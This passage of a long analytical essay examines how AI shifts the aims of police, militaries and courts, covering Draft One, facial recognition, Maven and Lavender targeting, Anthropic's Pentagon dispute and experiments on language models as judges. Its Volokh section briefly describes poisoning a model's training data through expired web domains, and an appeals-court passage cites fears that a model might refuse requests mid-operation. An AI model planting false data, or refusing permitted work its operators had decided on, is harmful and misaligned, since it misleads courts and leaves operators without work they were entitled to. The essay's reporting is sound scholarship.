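The Electronic Frontier Foundation found in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep its first draft, so once an officer had signed a report, nobody could tell which words the AI had written. An Axon manager had said this was deliberate, to spare police and prosecutors trouble over disclosure. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept reports written with such tools. California later passed a law, in force since January 2026, that requires police to say when AI helped to write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the report. Defence lawyers therefore have a draft to compare with the final report. The law came within two years of Draft One's launch, which is quick by the standards of police technology.

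### Facial recognition and the Bridges case

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to a likely match. South Wales Police began trials in 2017. Its software scanned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, on a shopping street in Cardiff that December and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and the system deleted his data almost at once. He argued that the scans still violated his right to privacy, but lost in the High Court in 2019.

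In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds. It held that the legal framework gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. The watchlist could include wanted people and suspects, but also anyone about whom the force wanted intelligence, which could be almost anybody. Because of these flaws in the framework, the court also found the force's data protection assessment deficient. Finally, it found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not reveal what data it had trained the system on, but the judges held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from its legal duty to check for such bias.

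The judges accepted the technology itself, and found that the two scans of Bridges were a proportionate intrusion, given how briefly the system held his data. They wanted written rules on whom police could look for and where, which officers could not stretch on the day. Such rules would come close to a limit on scope drift. But the judges did not say how narrow the rules had to be or require Parliament to write them, so police forces could satisfy the judgment by rewriting their own policies. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, issued national guidance in 2022.

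Use of facial recognition then grew quickly. London's Metropolitan Police reported that it had scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result. Each deployment may well have followed the force's policy, but the growth turned an occasional trial into a routine part of policing without a vote in Parliament.

At the start of 2026 the United Kingdom had no statute on police facial recognition. Forces relied on their general common-law powers to prevent crime, within limits set by human rights, data protection and equality law, a code of practice on surveillance cameras, the national guidance and their own policies. The Home Office acknowledged that this was hard for the public to follow, and in December 2025 it opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. In January 2026, before the consultation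 closed, the government announced that it would increase its facial recognition vans from 10 to 50.

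## Military targeting with AI

In Vietnam the US Army had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so it counted enemy dead. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there from 1964 to 1968, wanted to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and a body count was a sensible measure of that strategy. But officers' careers came to depend on the number, so units had reason to count dead civilians as fighters or to invent bodies. This was large-scale goal displacement. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta between December 1968 and May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy killed and 748 weapons captured, about 15 dead for each weapon. That ratio was a warning sign in the division's own reports, but the Army promoted its commander, Julian Ewell. The Army's inspector general later estimated that there had been 5,000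 to 7,000 civilian casualties. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Most said that units often inflated the count, and only 2% thought it a valid measure of progress.

The body count distorted the war after the shooting had happened. Software that finds targets is used before the shooting, and critics fear a similar substitution, in which forces strike whatever the system can find instead of what serves the aim of the war.

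### The CIA's second job

Before September 2001 the CIA mainly collected and analysed secrets, though it also had a long record of covert operations. Its director, George Tenet, later told the 9/11 Commission that when the agency became able to arm its Predator drones, he questioned whether he should be operating an armed aircraft. On 17 September 2001 President George W. Bush signed a secret order that let the agency kill or capture members of al-Qaeda. In Pakistan, where the United States was not officially at war, CIA drone strikes rose from a handful a year before 2008 to more than 100 in 2010.

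The Washington Post reported in September 2011 that the CIA's Counterterrorism Center had grown from about 300 staff to about 2,000, roughly a tenth of the agency's workforce. One in five CIA analysts was a "targeter", who looked for people to recruit, arrest or kill. If Wilson was right that an agency's daily tasks shape its purpose, killing had become part of the CIA's purpose.

The CIA's drone campaign also began to kill a wider range of people. It first targeted known al-Qaeda leaders, but phone data collected by the NSA, combined with long hours of drone video, let analysts pick out people by their behaviour. In "signature strikes", the CIA attacked groups of unidentified men because they behaved as it thought militants did.

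Politics created the demand, and drones let the White House meet it without risking pilots or sending in troops. Presidents authorised the strikes and told the congressional intelligence committees about them, but for years did not acknowledge the strikes publicly, so nobody openly decided to give a spy agency this role. The Obama administration tried in 2013 to move the strikes to the military, but Congress resisted. The Post reported in January 2014 that lawmakers had restricted the transfer through a secret annex to a spending bill. Some of them thought the CIA was more careful than the military. That may have been true, but the agency's overseers were now defending its new mission.

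### From finding to firing

US forces divide a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, which made the first step much harder to staff. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to recognise objects in this footage using computer vision. Google was an early partner. When its employees protested in 2018, the company said that the technology only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Google withdrew later that year, and Palantir, whose software the LAPD also used, took over.

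By 2019 the US military was using Maven to help select targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. While most surveillance was pointed at the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer who survived, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

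*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the present system, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. By 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. An operator can select a target that the software has detected, compare the available aircraft and weapons, order the strike and watch the result without changing screens. The Decoder cites reports by The Washington Post and The Guardian that in the Iran war the system also suggested and ranked targets, recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for a strike.

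| Step | What staff have to do | What the software adds |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice a possible target | Labels objects in video and satellite images |
| Fix | Confirm what it is and where it is | Puts all the sources on one map and supplies coordinates |
| Track | Follow it if it moves | Keeps detecting it in live video |
| Target | Decide whether to attack, with what, and whether that is lawful | Ranks targets, proposes weapons and evaluates legal grounds |
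| Engage | Fire | Lets a user send the order from the same screen |
| Assess | Check what the strike hit | Shows video of the result |

AI saves time mostly by speeding up the gathering and moving of information. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery told the writer Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast, and that language models had then increased the speed another fivefold. These models let analysts ask questions in plain language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Until 2026, Maven's language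 model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic.

Software can detect an object without identifying it correctly. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate was less than 30%. The software has improved since then, but rare targets are difficult even for a good model. Suppose it scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It detects 60 of the launchers and wrongly flags 99 lorries, 1% of the remaining vehicles. Then 99 of its 159 detections are wrong, and the lorry drivers' only protection is a person with enough time to check.

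### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's army had a shortage of targets. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that intelligence officers used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the war of May 2021, a new system produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them. One such system, which the army calls the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to strike.

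If making targets easy to generate were enough to change how an army fights, the change should have appeared in 2021. In November 2023 the Israeli magazine +972 compiled the army's figures for successive campaigns in Gaza. The last column shows the average number of targets per day.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
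| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023 (first 35 days) | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The army may not have counted targets the same way each time, but the 2021 campaign, with the new software, was no faster than those of 2008 and 2012 without it. The rate tripled only after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, when the Israeli government set out to destroy Hamas. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on the day of the attack the army gave mid-ranking officers permission to endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike, a much looser rule than before. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said it had continued to follow the law.

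According to the same report, the army used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and then turned to AI to find more. In earlier wars, running out of targets had been a reason to slow down or stop, but after October 2023 AI refilled the list.

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 about Lavender, a system that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. Like Chicago's Strategic Subject List, it used a person's contacts, but its ratings could lead to an air strike. At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. The officers said that the army approved it for wide use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Before the war, the army had marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, but now it included junior members and accepted the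 deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each of them. When commanders wanted more targets, staff lowered the score needed to count someone as a member.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 18 years of full-time work at an hour per name. People ordered this change, but it required AI because nobody could have run a campaign against that many individuals with the old methods.

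The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack is lawful. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot inspect the records. But the army did not dispute that the system existed, and an independent check can still last only 20 seconds. The officers' accounts are specific and broadly consistent with one another, which makes them hard to dismiss. If they are right, this was scope drift, because targeting expanded from commanders to the whole membership, and weight drift, because civilian lives counted for less in each decision.

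### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity, an average of about 320 a day.

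A rate of one strike every 86 seconds does not prove that staff had no time to think, because many teams work in parallel and planners prepare targets for the first night of a war long in advance. The drop in strikes after the first day suggests that planners had prepared targets in advance here. The research institute RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* identifies scale and pace as the new element of the campaign. No public source states how long US staff spent on each target, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

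RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Commanders can also fairly point out that politicians choose the war's aims and the rules for fighting it. The demand for fewer constraints came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rather than from software when he promised "no stupid rules of engagement", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*.

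On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed scores of children. It was the war's deadliest reported strike, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). The building had once been part of a military complex. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame, but The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that the targeting data may have been out of date.

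The available evidence suggests that AI was not at fault in the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from old information. Public sources showed a school on the site. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers would have had to compare them with older images to notice the changes. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence and that this directly contributed to the strike. Wes Bryant, who had advised the Pentagon on precision warfare and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that an image is only the start of a targeter's work.

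Computer vision can easily compare two satellite images of the same building. A military that can produce 1,000 targets in a day could presumably use the same tools to check 1,000 old entries for new walls. If it did not, the software had sped up the steps that lead to a strike but not the checks that can prevent one. That would be weight drift through the allocation of effort, without anyone deciding that precautions mattered less. The investigation's findings might show whether this happened, but the Pentagon had not released them by mid-July.

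A comparison from Somalia is also inconclusive. Maven arrived at a US special forces base there in December 2017, and Shabibi finds no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. But President Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of the country that March, so a rise in harm after Maven arrived could have come from either the software or the looser rules.

In both the Israeli and American cases, AI made targets easier to produce, which removed a limit on how long the army could keep striking once its political leaders wanted that. This is a weaker claim than the one critics make, because the supply of targets did not by itself cause either army to strike more. It is harder to establish whether the targets served the aim. The published total of 13,000, like the body count, measures effort and not whether Iran's government was any closer to doing what the United States wanted.

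### Cheap prediction and human judgement

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue in "Crimes of Dispassion" (2023) that the danger lies in killing systematically, and that some of the worst killing in history was orderly and unemotional. They are answering supporters of autonomous weapons, who often say that machines would be more humane because they feel no rage or fear. Systematic killing requires people to sort others into categories and then process the categories, which dulls the killers' moral sense and strips the targets of their individuality. The paper is about autonomous weapons, but a reviewer with 20 seconds per name works in much the way it describes.

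"Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy" (2020), by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, distinguishes a weapon's precision from the correct identification of its target. A missile that lands within metres of its coordinates is called accurate, even if the person or building there was not a proper target. Sensors cannot detect whether someone is a militant. Officials decide who counts as one, and the software then applies their category as though it were a physical property. The Minab strike is an example, since the weapon apparently worked but the target's label was years old.

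Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, in "Prediction and Judgment" (2022), draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same gap. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and judgement (a view of which outcomes matter and how much) more valuable. More predictions create more occasions to ask whether a target is worth hitting and how many bystanders it is worth killing, so armies should need more people with good judgement, at lower ranks as well as at the top. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do best in routine tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics, and worst in strategy.

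This account describes well what armies need, but it does not predict what they will do. Judgement is slow, and an officer can save time by deciding once for thousands of cases. A standing permission to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior fighter targeted is a human judgement, but it is made without considering the family in a particular flat. The disagreement with Renic and Schwarz is therefore about whether commanders use the time they save to think or to attack more targets. In Gaza, according to the officers, they used it to attack more targets.

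### Rules and offices inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike, though senior officials must review certain weapons before the military develops and fields them. It mainly covers weapons that select and attack targets. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve falls largely outside it, no matter how quickly the person approves them. Because the directive is departmental policy, a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress.

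In 2022, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, which included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise the forces. Congress wrote the centre into law, but a law cannot easily make a secretary listen to the centre's advice. In early 2025 news organisations reported that the new leadership planned to close it, and Bryant, its senior analyst on targeting, left that year. Nobody can know whether a fully staffed centre would have caught the error at Minab, but whether a target file was current was the kind of question its staff would ask. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

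Congress has had little success in finding out what happened. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the military began an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved. It also cites CNN's finding that the Pentagon delayed a review of the intelligence. On 13 July lawmakers demanded the results of the inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

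The Maven Smart System has spread well beyond targeting. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

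### A supplier that set limits

Anthropic accepted most military uses of Claude. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those two bans.

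The company explained its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for weapons without a human in the loop. He also argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. He said the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. This is an objection to letting "lawful" define what AI may be used for. The same problem applies to autonomous weapons, because much of the domestic rule is a directive that the Defense Department can itself rewrite.

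Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides' stated positions on these uses hardly differed, but they disagreed about who could rule them out. The Pentagon has a serious case, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a contractor's private ethics are an odd basis for limits on an army. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

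On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government. The war began the next day, with Claude still running inside Maven. The Pentagon had no quick substitute on its classified networks, so it required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months.

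Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. It also found that the company's limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used the model. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic's lack of access to the deployed model makes deliberate sabotage implausible,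 but the worry about reliability has some basis because a model's training can lead it to refuse requests. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that a contractor that is open about its restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

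The limits did little to check drift in the targeting itself. People were still approving strikes on Iran, so the campaign did not violate Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, and the company said it had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon can also replace a supplier. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their models on classified networks. The Army used much the same argument as Hegseth to persuade ITT in 1945, but that arrangement stayed secret for thirty years. Anthropic refused in public, which brought the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" before judges and voters within weeks.

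## Judges and generative AI

By the time American judges were deciding whether the Pentagon could punish Anthropic, many of their colleagues had begun to use language models at work. Courts had used risk scores for years, but each score estimates only one thing about a defendant. A language model can read both sides' arguments, apply a precedent and write an opinion, so it can help with or take over almost every part of a judge's job.

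Courts exist to settle disputes according to law and to explain their decisions. Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much a judge's own sense of fairness should affect those decisions. Formalists think judges should apply the rules whatever the consequences. Realists point out that judges often bend rules to avoid bad results, and many realists think this is part of the job. Critics of AI in court fear that its use will make judging formalist without anyone having decided that it should be.

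### Codified and equitable justice

The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman set out this fear in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), before language models could write a passable judicial opinion. They distinguish codified justice, which favours standard rules that give the same result in every similar case, from equitable justice, which relies on a judge's discretion and moral judgement in each case. Courts have always practised some of each.

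In Re and Solow-Niederman's account, busy courts adopt AI because it offers speed and at least the appearance of impartiality. It does best where the law depends on measurable facts, and there it produces consistent results cheaply. Lawyers and the public get used to this and come to equate justice with consistency. Discretion then starts to look like delay or bias, which makes people want more AI. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the largest effect in criminal cases and appeals, where people now care most about moral judgement.

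Their example is murder, which in some American states includes unintentional killings by people who acted with a "malignant heart", meaning extreme indifference to human life. If AI delivered accurate results in most criminal cases by concentrating on measurable data, defendants' demands that a human consider the state of their hearts could come to seem a distracting inefficiency. Legislators could easily remove that inefficiency by dropping the moral element and defining murder by facts that a machine can check.

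The new law might, for instance, define murder to include killing a pedestrian while driving at more than twice the speed limit. Two drivers might each kill a pedestrian at 65 miles per hour in a 30 zone, one while racing a friend and the other while taking their bleeding child to hospital. Under the old law, a jury could convict the racer of murder and the parent of something much less serious. Under the new law, both are guilty of murder, and courts that convict both are treating like cases alike as the law now defines them.

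If a legislature rewrote the law in this way, the change would be authorised. But the drift would have come earlier, as judges and lawyers came to see the moral question as a nuisance. Legislators would be adapting the law to a method the courts already used, much as the Danish parliament did with burglars' DNA.

Chamberland (2024) similarly argues in *Automating the science and art of judging* that automation strengthens the side of judging that resembles a science and weakens the side that resembles an art, because judging must be described as a formal task before it can be automated. This argument is more convincing for older software, whose rules a programmer had to write down, than for language models, which learn from text. Chamberland also treats automation as part of what the sociologist Max Weber called the rationalisation of law, a trend much older than computers. The federal sentencing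 guidelines of 1987, for example, used a printed grid to push American judges towards standard sentences, so a court that relies more on formal rules after adopting AI may only be continuing that trend.

### Volokh's persuasion test

The law professor Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that people should judge an AI judge by its results. He is much more hopeful than Re. He proposes a test in which a program and ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing who did it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human, since courts cannot hire only the best people.

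On legal questions, Volokh's panel of experts grades an AI's opinion by how persuasive it is. An AI that can write a winning brief for either side can also write the best opinion for each possible result and pick the most persuasive one. If the experts find that opinion convincing, Volokh argues, they have concluded that its result is correct. He would introduce such systems in stages, starting with courtroom interpreters and then programs that draft opinions for judges. If judges kept adopting the drafts, he thinks it would make sense to let the program decide cases, though this would probably require constitutional amendments.

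Volokh worries more about hacking than about whether a machine can be wise. A company with a large lawsuit pending could easily afford to plant a false fact in a model's training data. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports that a speaker cited research by Google computer scientists showing that someone could do this by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains and filling them with false material.

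The best argument for AI judges is that most people now get little justice from courts. A tenant whose landlord keeps a $1,500 deposit may have to miss two days' work and pay a lawyer more than the claim is worth, so many tenants give up. Morrison, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, accepts that the cost of American courts shuts many people out and that a machine without a salary could rule in minutes. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that speakers at a Stanford conference in April described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings and courts where three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer.

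Morrison still opposes replacing judges, because morality is part of justice and a machine has no conscience, only the values of whoever programmed it. Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected to Volokh on different grounds. "The process is the point of the exercise," he said in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018). On this view, people are entitled to have a human consider their case, whatever the quality of the resulting opinion. That seems right for a murder trial, but human consideration may not matter much to the tenant who wants the deposit back.

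Volokh's test also has a weakness that follows from Re and Solow-Niederman's argument. The experts on the panel are lawyers, whose idea of a good opinion may change as they work with AI. If they come to value consistency above all, consistent opinions will persuade them, and the program will pass partly because of the change that critics fear. The panel also reads opinions one at a time, so it would not notice if a program gave slightly less weight to mercy in each of 10,000 persuasive opinions.

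### The same appeal before judges and a model

The best evidence on how language models judge comes from experiments that Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran began publishing in January 2025. In *Judge AI* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. A general had been convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia by supporting the army that committed them, and the legal issue on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

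The earlier study had varied two things. Each judge received a precedent that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The general was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. His character after the war had no obvious bearing on his guilt. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

The model's decisions depended on the precedent and not on the general's character, while the judges' decisions depended on his character and not on the precedent. The gap was widest when the general was remorseful and the precedent favoured conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and 91% of law students who had taken the same test upheld it, but only about 40% of the judges did. No judge mentioned sympathy when explaining a decision. (Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of what they had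 decided, though they had only an hour.)

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o noted the general's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it again upheld the conviction, adding some remarks on how well the precedent served justice. Sympathy affected its answers only when they asked it to review the trial court as a scholar instead of deciding as a judge. Posner and Saran suspect that models have learned the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply the law, because judges' opinions and most textbooks describe it that way.

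The experiment has some weaknesses. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case. GPT-4o leaned towards upholding convictions, and a precedent for reversal lowered the rate at which it upheld them by only about 22 percentage points. The full trial judgment, which averaged about 164,000 words, was too long for the model, so it worked from a summary. Posner and Saran suggest that summaries may have removed the sympathetic details, but by their own description those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which the model received in full.

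They repeated the test 14 times with other models and settings, and 12 of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight runs where the model received every document, though one of those effects was reversed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the group, produced the results furthest from the judges'.

### A car crash and a damages cap

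War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with an ordinary road accident case that 61 federal judges had considered. A woman is terribly injured while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain and disfigurement at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. The accident happened in one of these states and both friends lived in the other, so the judge must choose which state's law applies. In some versions the case is in a Wyoming court, which uses the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it is in a South Dakota court, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, usually the one where both people live.

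The table shows how often each model, and the judges, chose the legally correct state. Each model decided the case 200 times.

| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges did little better than chance, and they tended to err against applying the cap. The correct answer called for it in 46% of their cases, and they applied it in 31%. They avoided it more often under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's fixed rule. Posner and Saran think some judges were simply confused about the facts, while others thought it unjust to take $500,000 from a badly injured woman and used the flexible standard to avoid it. They also doubt that South Dakota law has only one right answer.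 If it has several, some of the judges' answers were wrongly counted as errors, and the gap between them and GPT-5 is smaller than it appears in the table.

If courts handed such cases to GPT-5, the wish to compensate victims in full would stop affecting the results, although no statute had changed. That would be weight drift by the judges' understanding of their job. The Kansas legislators who passed the cap might reply that the judges had already drifted and that the software was correcting this. Which side is right depends on whether the courts' mission is what the statutes say or what judges have long taken it to be, and measuring accuracy cannot settle that.

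Posner and Saran conclude from the war crimes case that the model is probably the worse judge, because it decided like a student and nobody wants students as judges. This is not a strong argument, because students lack a judge's experience of running trials and deciding whom to believe, and the experiment did not test those skills. A good student may well be better than a judge at applying a precedent to agreed facts.

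Their stronger argument is that judges differ in philosophy, so when one court reaches a bad result, another may decide differently, and the disagreement helps the law develop. A single model would apply the same view in every court. Posner also objects that nobody can tell if a model's stated reasons are its real ones, but the same is true of the judges who never mentioned sympathy. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that in a close case he would still want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it."

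### Treating consistency as accuracy

Some researchers build the preference for codified justice into their measurements. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that models and judges chose. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, it uses the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, which the study presents as a sign of greater accuracy.

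Suppose three judges read the same file and choose prison sentences of two, four and six years. The average is four years, and the judges' sentences differ from it by 1.33 years on average. If a program's sentence is four and a half years, it differs by only half a year, so the program looks more accurate than the judges as a group. That conclusion is fair if the judges differ because of mood or carelessness. But if the judge who chose two years saw something in the file that the others missed, measuring against the average ranks the best decision as one of the two worst.

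China has built a similar preference into the software its judges use. The Supreme People's Court has promoted "smart courts" since about 2016. Morrison describes a Chinese "robojudge" that takes a litigant's facts and requested remedy and returns a binding judgment. But her source is a lecture, and in 2022 the Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI must never replace a judge's decision, however advanced it becomes. A more common tool finds similar past judgments for the judge to consult. In some courts, software also warns judges whose drafts depart too far from those judgments.

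Suppose courts have usually given between 24 and 36 months for a certain theft. A judge drafts a sentence of 15 months, and the software flags it. Superiors may ask the judge to explain a 15-month sentence, but nobody will ask about one of 24 months. If the judge raises the sentence to 24 months, that sentence enters the database, and next year's range is based on one fewer lenient example. Sentences could converge without anyone ordering judges to be stricter.

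China's leaders already wanted similar judgments in similar cases before courts adopted the software, partly to limit corruption and local influence. The Supreme People's Court is entitled to pursue that aim, and the software made the policy easier to enforce. There is little public evidence on how often judges change a draft after a warning from the software, so it is hard to say how much discretion they have lost.

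### Faster courts and private arbitrators

Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe a randomised trial of JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, which they ran with the country's judiciary. They divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

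Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. Courts in districts with a typical share of judges with the specific training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing improved a little. Judges mostly used the assistant to clarify points of law and improve their drafts, and there is no sign that they let it make their decisions.

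This is good evidence that AI can help overloaded courts, and for someone who has waited years for a hearing, that help may be most of what matters. The study also looked for religious and gender bias in the judges' language and found little change. But it measured speed, appeals and writing, not whether judges listened as carefully or showed mercy as often, which is harder to count. Court leaders who see these gains will want more of them. New York's police commanders were in a similar position in 1994, when their figures measured something valuable but only part of the job.

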